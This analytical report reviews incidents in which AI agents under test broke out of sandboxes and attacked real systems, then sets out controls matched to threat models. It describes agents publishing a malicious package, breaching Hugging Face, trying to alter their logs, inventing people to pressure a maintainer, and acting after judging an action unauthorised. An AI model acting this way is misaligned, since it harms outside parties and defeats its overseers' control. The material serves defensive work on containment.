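- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the company it had broken into was real.

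Anthropic finds the last case encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that reviewers should check the prompt as part of the sandbox's configuration. If the prompt describes the sandbox wrongly, a model that would stop if it knew a target was real may not realise that it is.

Evidence of the earliest incidents had been available since April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

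Six runs in 141,006 does not measure how often Claude attacks real systems, because Anthropic does not say how many of those runs had an open connection. An agent without one could not have attacked anyone outside.

### UK AISI: a network left open

UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in late July. It isolated the agents in virtual machines but gave them open internet access, as a human attacker would have. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

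Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures cannot serve as general rates, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. This reuse was possible because the runs had separate sandboxes but shared the public internet.

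No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack UK AISI's own systems. A review that asked only whether the agents could escape would have approved the arrangement, which did work in that respect. The mistake was to keep accepting the risk of open internet access. UK AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is another reason for an approval to specify the model it covers.

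Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. UK AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), says that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. Such instructions take little effort and are worth adding, but the OpenAI case gives little reason to rely on them. Some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but did it anyway. One hesitated for that reason, then continued after another agent told it to.

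### Tasks that the agents could not complete

In all three cases, agents often went beyond their task when they could not complete it as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to real companies after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

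Evaluators can reduce this pressure by confirming that each task has a solution inside the sandbox and by letting the agent report that a task seems impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to report this, and UK AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable. These steps will help only in part, because in some of UK AISI's runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still took unsanctioned action.

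### Noticing that prevention has failed

OpenAI watched its servers and network. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July contradict Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI, who told The Stack in July that OpenAI's environment appeared to have had no monitoring at all. OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or attacks, but it did not run them on these evaluations. UK AISI likewise relied on general security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic but was not designed to follow what an agent was doing.

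OpenAI later replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a favourable test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the July behaviour in mind. The 30 minutes also seem to be counted from a late starting point, because in OpenAI's own timeline agents reached an outside website early on 8 July, about three days before the breach.

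An incident in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model got onto the internet through a misconfiguration in name lookups. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to examine the alert three minutes later, whereas OpenAI had needed 11 days in July.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning and actions depend on accurate records. OpenAI's agents tried to alter their records, but OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an operator also needs network logs from a machine the agent cannot reach, so investigators can compare what the agent appears to have done with what it sent.

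### Stopping the run

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the run. UK AISI's evaluation team began examining the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on 28 July. Within an hour, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. At OpenAI, the staff on call on 27 June judged the alert without knowing what another team had seen a month earlier.

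OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, responders would have had to pause the run, because the alarm was genuine.

The September incident raises doubts about how well the new process works. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the complaint's account of what appears to be the same event. The complaint alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for two hours after detection, until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI had solved much of the problem of detecting such runs but could not yet stop them promptly.

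How quickly people must act depends on what the agent can do. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from controlling a single server process to controlling several clusters, so pausing them within 30 minutes would have prevented most of the damage. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour but still ran on 15 systems. If an agent can publish software or send messages to strangers, people can't react fast enough to be the only safeguard, and the system must block such actions or halt the run automatically.

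In TechRadar, Coder's chief executive proposes an arrangement modelled on nuclear power stations, in which automatic controls would act first, a safety officer on site would act second, and an outside regulator would mainly audit both. OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. False alarms are a real objection to automatic shutdown, since interrupting a long training run is expensive. The objection is weaker for an evaluation, which the operator can usually repeat.

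After a responder stops one run, the model may still be running elsewhere. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads of the model family involved, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. Without a list of where a model is running, a responder cannot tell whether an order to stop it has taken full effect.

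### Cleaning up, telling others and starting again

After stopping the agents, responders have to remove whatever access the agents gained. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on the mirror, and used it to regain administrator rights. The operator therefore has to replace the keys and rebuild any machine it can no longer trust, as well as delete the accounts that agents created. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and began to rebuild the whole cluster.

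The operator also has to warn outsiders, who may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published. OpenAI was slower after its models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites during training in June. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner.

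Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own machines to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model in advance.

Restarting agent runs needs as much care as stopping them. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after blocking the known flaw, but before the responsible leaders understood what the agents had been doing. Its new rules specify who may approve a restart. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code, and it reports that meeting the new security standards has taken a lot of money and time.

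### More capable models, or a badly designed sandbox?

OpenAI's main explanation is that the threat has changed. Its agents worked for days without human direction, shared what they found, and combined weaknesses that might each have looked minor when assessed separately. The company advises others to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human attention.

Outside critics consider this too flattering to OpenAI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic isolation failure because every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared component with network access. He points out that browser developers expect attackers to escape their sandboxes eventually, so they limit the damage in advance. Coder's chief executive believes a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. His company has a commercial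 interest, but Horatau's argument rests on facts OpenAI has published.

The critics are right about the defect, because the mirror kept its internet connection even after the repairs of early July. OpenAI eventually removed the mirror from this research environment, which suggests the work could continue without it. OpenAI also knew it was giving a hacking task to an unusually persistent model with reduced safeguards. Bhardwaj's talk shows that at least some OpenAI staff already regarded models as possible attackers.

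The models' greater capability still explains why an old kind of defect became so harmful. On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed. By 26 May, others had succeeded, partly by using information agents had shared. An ordinary program would probably never have tried. But capability explains much less of Anthropic's case, in which nothing blocked the way out and the attacks were simple.

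Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that it had rewarded models for solving tasks by probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune article, describes an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. They found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. If they are right, OpenAI's grading gave agents a reason to test the boundary its security staff had to defend.

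Outsiders cannot yet determine how much each cause contributed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their review did not cover its internal investigation or its planned fixes. As a result, nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's account of the missed signs. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data.

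The published cases may also be only some of those that occurred. California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and that it had made 27 of those cases public. Even if the figure is correct, those cases were not necessarily all successful attacks.

### What tests with reduced safeguards can show

In all these evaluations, the models ran without some of the protections that customers' models have, which evaluators remove to measure everything a model can do. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's commercial products. These are the companies' own findings, but the safeguards very likely make some difference.

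The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent will attack somebody. They are better evidence of mistakes by the people around the agent, who trusted a shared service, left a connection unchecked, or kept to a decision made for weaker models, as any company could with any agent.

Some incidents began with ordinary tasks rather than requests to hack. The agent that attacked the mirror in May was filling in a spreadsheet. In one of the Australian cases, an experimental model had to find the state of Victoria's public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not find the figure, it gained access to a non-public part of a government statistics service and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records.

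Both were research models in training, so ordinary customers would not have been using them. But OpenAI measured its hundredfold reduction with its own harness and prompt, so customers who build their own harness, write their own system prompt and turn off approvals cannot count on the same reduction.

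## Which controls are enough under which threat model?

A company wants a coding agent to fix bugs in a private repository. The agent reads public repositories to see how other projects use a library, installs packages to run the tests, and uploads its changes to the private repository. It works overnight, so nobody answers permission prompts. At first it runs in an ordinary container with open internet access, and the key to all the company's repositories is in an environment variable. The company wants to protect its source code, the key, and whatever else the container's host can reach.

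How much of this the company has to change depends on the adversary it assumes. A control counts as necessary here if, without it, that adversary could fairly easily cause a serious loss.

### Mistakes and planted text

If the company worries only about an agent that errs or exceeds its task, it should change the key first. The current key can write to every repository, so a confused agent could damage all of them. A better key would cover only this repository. The repository's server would also let the agent add a new branch (a separate line of changes) but not delete or overwrite the main one. Because the server enforces this rule, it still works if everything in the sandbox goes wrong. The company also needs a backup, limits on computing resources and running time, and a person who reads each change before merging it into the main branch.

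The agent should work on a copy of the project, but an operator can easily expose the original by accident. If the operator starts a sandbox with the "run" command in Docker's product and names no folder, the agent can change or delete anything in the current folder, including hidden files and build scripts. The "create" command shares no host folder if none is named.

A microVM adds little protection against an overeager agent, which isn't looking for a flaw in the kernel. Network rules add somewhat more, since the agent might paste private code into a public bug report while asking for help, though it would need an account to post one. Some protections in the harness require a person to respond. In its default mode, for example, Claude Code prompts the user before removing the working folder, even if the user has already allowed the removal command. Anthropic calls this a permission gate,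 not a sandbox. Even with all the necessary controls in place, the agent may make a plausible mistake that the human reviewer accepts.

Restricting network access matters much more when the threat includes prompt injection. An attacker who plants text in a public repository can steal private code only if the agent reads the text, has access to the code, and can send the code out. The task requires the first two, so the company has to restrict what the agent can send out.

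A list of permitted host names is too coarse if the public and private repositories are on the same site. METR's platform, Hawk, also accepts finer rules that specify a host, the permitted types of request, the permitted paths and, if necessary, a credential for the proxy to add. A proxy with such rules could allow downloads from any repository on the site and uploads only to the private one. The order of the rules matters because the proxy applies the first one that matches a request, so a broad rule at the top would override a narrow one below.

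Hawk does not accept these rules on the two restrictive networks for its Kata microVMs. On those networks, an agent can copy a repository from GitHub but not upload to it, so the harness would have to upload the changes from outside. With either arrangement, the agent can still send data out in a request to a permitted host.

The company can close most of the remaining routes by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, the sandbox downloads the public repositories and packages but holds no private code. The operator then closes the connection, as Vercel suggests, turns off any web tools that run at the model's provider, and adds the private code. If the agent needs another package during the second stage, it has to do without it. Planted text in the downloaded repositories may still steer the agent at that stage, but the agent can then send the code only to the private repository.

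The company should also have a proxy hold the repository key, and protect the files that start programs or loosen the harness's rules. A stronger kernel boundary helps less, because most of these attacks use actions the sandbox permits. However, planted text could also get the agent to attack a known kernel flaw. The attacker's best remaining option is to have the agent write a subtle flaw into the company's own code.

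### Hostile customers and hostile packages

If only trusted staff can give the agent tasks, the company can leave hostile users out of its threat model and record why. If it later sells the agent as a service, any customer can run any code, and a kernel shared between customers is no longer acceptable. The company then needs gVisor or a microVM for each customer, separate caches and credentials, quotas, and limits on which outside systems a sandbox can attack. Approval prompts add almost no protection, because a hostile customer would be approving his own agent's actions.

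gVisor could make this particular agent slow. Anthropic estimates that it adds almost no delay to pure computation, roughly doubles the time of simple system calls, and can make work that opens and closes many files 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages is often work of that kind. Anthropic still considers the extra isolation worth the cost in many services with several tenants.

Customers must also be isolated from each other on the network. METR's cluster separates runs by restricting the traffic each sandbox sends, and METR warns that nothing else protects other programs in the cluster. An operator who put a customer's database there would have to protect it separately. Even a careful service still faces the risks that many reviews exclude: side channels, the control plane, and unpublished flaws.

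A malicious package can run code when the agent installs it and again whenever a test loads it. Installing packages before private code enters the sandbox protects that code during installation, but the package is still there when the code arrives. Closing the network connection before adding the code stops the package from sending it out, and the package can't steal keys that are kept out of the sandbox.

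Checks on tool calls add little against this adversary, because the harness can check only the request to install a package, not what the package does once it runs. NVIDIA prefers restrictions enforced by the operating system, which apply to every process in the sandbox however it started. A company facing this adversary also needs to pin the package versions it has reviewed, start each run in a fresh environment, and run any MCP servers inside the sandbox. A kernel boundary is also worth having, since a package can exploit a published kernel flaw. At a minimum, the company must keep the host's kernel up to date.

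None of this helps once the package leaves the sandbox. If the agent adds it to the project's list of dependencies and the reviewer accepts the change, the package will run on colleagues' computers and production servers.

### A model that looks for a way out

If the model may try to break out of the sandbox, everything the sandbox can contact is a target, including the proxy, the package source, the repository's server, and the harness that reads the agent's output. The company needs gVisor or a microVM with current updates, a separate credential for each run, logs on another machine, and monitoring that can stop a run automatically. It also needs a firewall outside the proxy, so that an agent that takes over the proxy cannot reach the whole internet. Instructions in the prompt add little, and so do permission rules if the harness that enforces them runs inside the sandbox, because an agent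 that controls the sandbox can change the rules.

METR documents one remaining risk on its own platform. The cluster's check on new containers would stop even a compromised harness from starting a container with forbidden privileges, but the harness could still change the network rules, which the check does not cover. A model whose output compromised the harness might therefore be able to give itself internet access.

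| Assumed adversary | Controls this company needs | Controls that add little | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that errs | A key for one repository; a protected main branch; a backup; limits on resources and time; human review before merging | A microVM; inspection of network traffic | A plausible mistake gets past the reviewer |
| An attacker who plants text | The same, plus a proxy that holds the key, no open connection while private code is present, and protected settings files | Lists of forbidden commands; to a lesser extent, a microVM | The agent writes a planted flaw into the company's code |
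| A hostile customer | gVisor or a microVM for each customer; separate caches and credentials; quotas; limits on outside targets | Approval prompts | Unpublished flaws, side channels and attacks on the control plane |
| A malicious package | Reviewed versions; no key in the sandbox; no connection after installation; a fresh environment for each run | Checks on tool calls; a model that resists planted text | The package reaches colleagues' computers and production |
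| A capable model | Up-to-date gVisor or microVM; a firewall outside the proxy; a credential for each run; outside logs; automatic shutdown | Instructions in the prompt; rules enforced inside the sandbox | Unpublished flaws, an attack on the harness, or a deliberate flaw in the code |

### Rules built on prompt injection

NVIDIA's red team requires three controls and recommends six others. It built the list around the threat of prompt injection, so the list should fit the second row of the table best.

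| Control | Status | Where this company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict outgoing connections | Required | Against every adversary except an honest agent |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Required | Wherever the sandbox can see the host's folders |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Against planted text, malicious packages and capable models |
| Prevent reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Wherever the sandbox can see the host's folders |
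| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Against malicious packages and tools, if the agent runs in an editor |
| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's by virtualization | Recommended | Against hostile customers and capable models, unless gVisor does the job |
| Ask the user about each exception separately | Recommended | Only while someone is there to answer |
| Keep secrets out of the agent's reach by injecting them | Recommended | Against everyone who might steal the key |
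| Manage the sandbox's lifecycle | Recommended | Against anything that could survive into the next run |

NVIDIA's required controls do fit this company's case. NVIDIA says they mitigate the most serious attacks that prompt injection makes possible and, used together, block simple techniques already seen in practice. It also tells readers to adapt the list to their own use and tolerance for risk. This company should also require secret injection, because its agent has a key that lets it change the company's code.

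One of NVIDIA's examples would weaken that protection. In its scheme for deciding which actions need approval, NVIDIA suggests permitting specific operations that a task requires, such as reading a particular private key for GitLab. A developer who watches every step might accept that, but an agent that reads strangers' repositories unattended should not be able to open the key file at all.

The list is less suited to the other adversaries. A service with hostile customers could implement all three required controls and still run every customer's code on one kernel. None of the nine controls covers logs or limits on computing resources. NVIDIA also leaves it to the user to deal with manipulated output, which in this case is the code the agent delivers.

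### Two levels of isolation

METR has two isolation levels, "standard" and "strict", and advises evaluators to use strict for every evaluation that can run under it. Strict removes most of the privileges that containers have under standard, no longer lets the task's author decide on network access, and replaces the ordinary container with gVisor or a microVM.

Standard restricts more than its name suggests. A sandbox starts without internet access, lacks the privilege that most container escapes depend on, and gets a new disk for each attempt at a task. But the agent may be root, programs can gain privileges they did not start with, and only the host's kernel separates the agent from the machine. Unless the evaluator asks, Strict does not run the agent as an ordinary user or make the system's files read-only. Both measures are common, but most tasks would not work with them.

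Neither level specifies an adversary, so the company has to compare them with its own table. Standard would be enough for an agent that only makes mistakes, provided the key has narrow permissions and the main branch is protected. Strict has the kernel boundary needed against hostile customers and capable models. METR designed it for evaluations, so it lacks the separate caches, billing limits and protected control plane that a commercial service needs.

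If the company ran its agent at the strict setting and permitted only the public code site and the package registry, the agent could copy repositories and install packages but not upload its changes. If the company adds a rule that allows uploads to the private repository, the proxy passes on every upload that matches the rule, even if the code contains a planted flaw. METR describes this limit when it writes that isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." A stronger virtual machine would not change which code the agent uploads.

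For high-risk runs, METR recommends combining isolation with human approval, so that a person can review tool calls live and end a run that exceeds its scope. Nobody is watching when an agent runs overnight. Review before merging is the nearest substitute, but it comes too late if something runs the new branch first. Many companies have a build server that automatically tests each new branch, often with its own credentials. This company should either hold back those tests until someone has read the change or run them in a sandbox as restricted as the agent's.

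### Many runs and several layers

Once the controls are in place, someone has to decide whether the remaining chance of failure is small enough. Two calculations show why a low probability can be misleading. Their figures are illustrative and were not measured on any product.

Suppose the chance of a breach is 1 in 100,000 for each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that a single run goes well is 0.99999, and the chance that 100,000 runs all go well is that number multiplied by itself 100,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

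> 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Over 1,000 runs, the same sandbox would have about a 1% chance of a breach. A pilot could therefore look safe and the full service could then fail with no change to the sandbox. The larger number of runs is realistic, since Anthropic's search for past incidents covered 141,006 evaluation runs.

Real runs are rarely independent, because they share a model, a sandbox design and often a proxy. If one hidden flaw affects them all, breaches come in clusters. The average could still be one per 100,000 runs, but the company might see none for years and then dozens in a night. The chance of at least one breach would therefore be lower than the 63% for independent runs. If agents can also leave notes for one another, the chance of a breach per run does not stay constant, because later agents start with what earlier ones learned.

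The second calculation concerns layers. Suppose two layers each fail 1% of the time:

> chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of the time. If a single fault disables both, the second factor is 100%, so they fail together up to 1% of the time and the second layer has not reduced the risk.

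CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes containment with seven independent layers, each designed on the assumption that the others may fail. This is a good design rule, but it doesn't make the layers' failures independent. If each layer failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, all seven would fail together once in 100 trillion cases, which is safer than any real system.

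For this company, the most likely shared fault is in the proxy. In Anthropic's recommended arrangement, a single proxy can enforce the allowlist, hold the keys and log the traffic, which is convenient and works well against planted text. But an agent that took over the proxy would defeat all three controls. A second filter inside the same proxy would add little protection, while a separate firewall would add more, especially if different people administer it with different credentials.

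### What counts as evidence

The company should test each necessary control by attempting the action it is supposed to stop, in the sandbox the company will actually use, because a diagram of the controls is not evidence that they work. From inside the sandbox, a tester can try to overwrite the main branch, upload to another repository, contact an unlisted host, find the key and change a protected settings file.

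E2B's *Internet access* explains that the product's firewall, like one of METR's proxies, accepts a connection before dealing with the destination, so a blocked connection may look successful from inside the sandbox. The test should therefore check for a real response from the destination, such as a web server's status code. A tester can also make the opposite mistake and record a refusal when the test server was switched off. Repeating the attempt with the destination on the allowlist would reveal this.

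The company also needs evidence of the settings in force during a run, which may differ from those on the administrator's screen. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a sandbox that restricts file and network access for agents in automated workflows. By default, if the sandbox cannot start, the agent runs without it and the job's log shows a warning. The administrator's network rules then do not apply, and the agent can contact anything that its host machine can. One missing component removes both the file and network restrictions, which is the kind of shared fault in the second calculation.

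Administrators can change this default so that the job fails if the sandbox is missing or cannot start. The company should do so, but the setting relies on a command inside the job. A project that supplies its own image or setup script controls which program that command runs, so GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation for such a project. If an agent is allowed to edit the setup script, its edits should take effect only after review.

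METR's strict level prevents a run from starting if one of its controls is unavailable, which is a better default for unattended work. Even so, METR tells users to check the generated settings before assuming that gVisor is on. Five settings can determine which runtime a sandbox gets, and the one with the highest priority takes effect.

Reviewers also need patch records from the installed system. In an earlier version of their study, Andronchik and Lokhmakov concluded that Daytona's users were exposed to three runc flaws that Ubuntu's makers had declined to fix in its standard package. They later found that Daytona instructs users to install Docker, which comes with its own, corrected version of runc. They changed their verdict for the normal installation, but anyone who uses Ubuntu's package instead is still exposed. They could not determine whether one Firecracker flaw was fixed in E2B,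 because E2B builds a modified version of Firecracker and its release notes do not list every fix.

Outside testers are valuable because they don't share the builders' assumptions, but a clean result covers only the methods they tried. It is also weak evidence about very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a breach is below 1 in 100,000 per run, testers would need about 300,000 independent runs without a breach, and even those runs would represent only the attackers they had simulated.

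Andronchik and Lokhmakov allow five verdicts for a test: pass, fail, partial, inconclusive and skipped. They insist that an inconclusive result is neither a pass nor a fail, and they mark a check inconclusive if two runs within an hour on the same machine give different verdicts. A team with a deadline will be tempted to read "we found no problem" as a pass. Someone has to repair the control after a failed test, or get better evidence after an inconclusive one. If the control is necessary, neither result justifies approving the sandbox.

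### When the model's text looks safe

A supplier may offer a different kind of evidence, such as tests in which the model refuses harmful requests. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared what models wrote with what they did. It used 600 attacks, including instructions hidden in documents and tool results and attempts to plant false memories. Each attack was tried on five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with four versions of the safety instructions in the prompt, for a total of 12,000 combinations.

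Each combination had two parts. In the first, the model only wrote a reply, and another model judged whether the reply went along with the attack. In the second, the model had working tools in an isolated test environment, and an ordinary program checked for harmful changes to files, messages, databases and other stored data. The program found harm in 347 combinations. In 291 of these (84%), the model's written reply had passed the check in the first part.

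The two parts were separate model calls with different prompts and tools, so the judge did not necessarily overlook anything. The 84% is also less surprising than it seems, because about 85% of all combinations passed the text check. Based on the published counts, harm occurred in 2.9% of the combinations that passed the text check and 3.1% of those that failed. Across the whole test, then, a model's written reply barely predicted whether it would do harm once it had tools.

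Safety instructions helped more. Harm occurred in 124 of 3,000 combinations without them, and in 71 to 76 with each of the three sets of instructions. Tian and colleagues still conclude that deployed systems need permissions enforced at runtime, monitoring, and human approval of irreversible actions. They chose the attacks to put models under stress, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary agent causes harm. For the company, the practical lesson is to check the repository after a test rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did.

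### One score, or none?

Now that the company has a long table and several kinds of evidence, its managers may reasonably ask which product is best. georgebuilds published the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy to make such comparisons possible, since people use "sandboxed" for anything from a microVM to a read-only folder. In the TechRadar article, Coder's chief executive found that several other frameworks list threats, help organisations manage risk, or rate how much an agent may do alone. None let him score and compare how well sandboxes contain agents. With a common scale, a buyer can also see which facts a supplier has not disclosed.

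Andronchik and Lokhmakov ask four questions about each product: how hard it is to escape, what code inside it can learn about the host, whether the operator can harden it further, and whether fixes arrive promptly. They do not combine their measurements into a single score because, they argue, the measurements concern different problems with different remedies, and operators weigh those problems differently.

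No product got a clear yes to all four questions. microsandbox got three, more than any other, but fell short on escape because its engine is the only one with neither published flaws nor public testing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore warn readers not to treat it as the best overall. gVisor was the only product with a clear yes on escape. If the company assumes a capable model, that answer should count for more than two of the others together.

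georgebuilds' taxonomy gives E2B's isolation the highest strength, 4, because E2B uses microVMs. But when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked the version that customers run on their own servers, it was missing the fix for a serious flaw. Both findings can be correct, because the taxonomy scores the kind of boundary and has no layer for updates.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. The taxonomy publishes separate scores for each of its seven layers, and it loses the most information when it turns them into a verdict that a threat is "addressed". Andronchik and Lokhmakov's four answers also depend on a choice of thresholds. A product fails on escape only if it has at least three published escape flaws and leaves the host's kernel unfiltered, so a product that nobody has examined cannot fail on escape.

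The company can use the separate scores if it sets a minimum for each layer according to its threat model. For example, georgebuilds describes combining Claude Code's local sandbox with nono, a tool that keeps keys in a proxy. This combination scores 3 on every layer except resource limits, where it has no score. With a resource limit added, and after testing, it could be adequate for a developer who worries about planted text. It would not be adequate for a service with hostile customers, even though the average of its seven scores would be the same, because the taxonomy's own guide asks for level 4 isolation when the code is untrusted.
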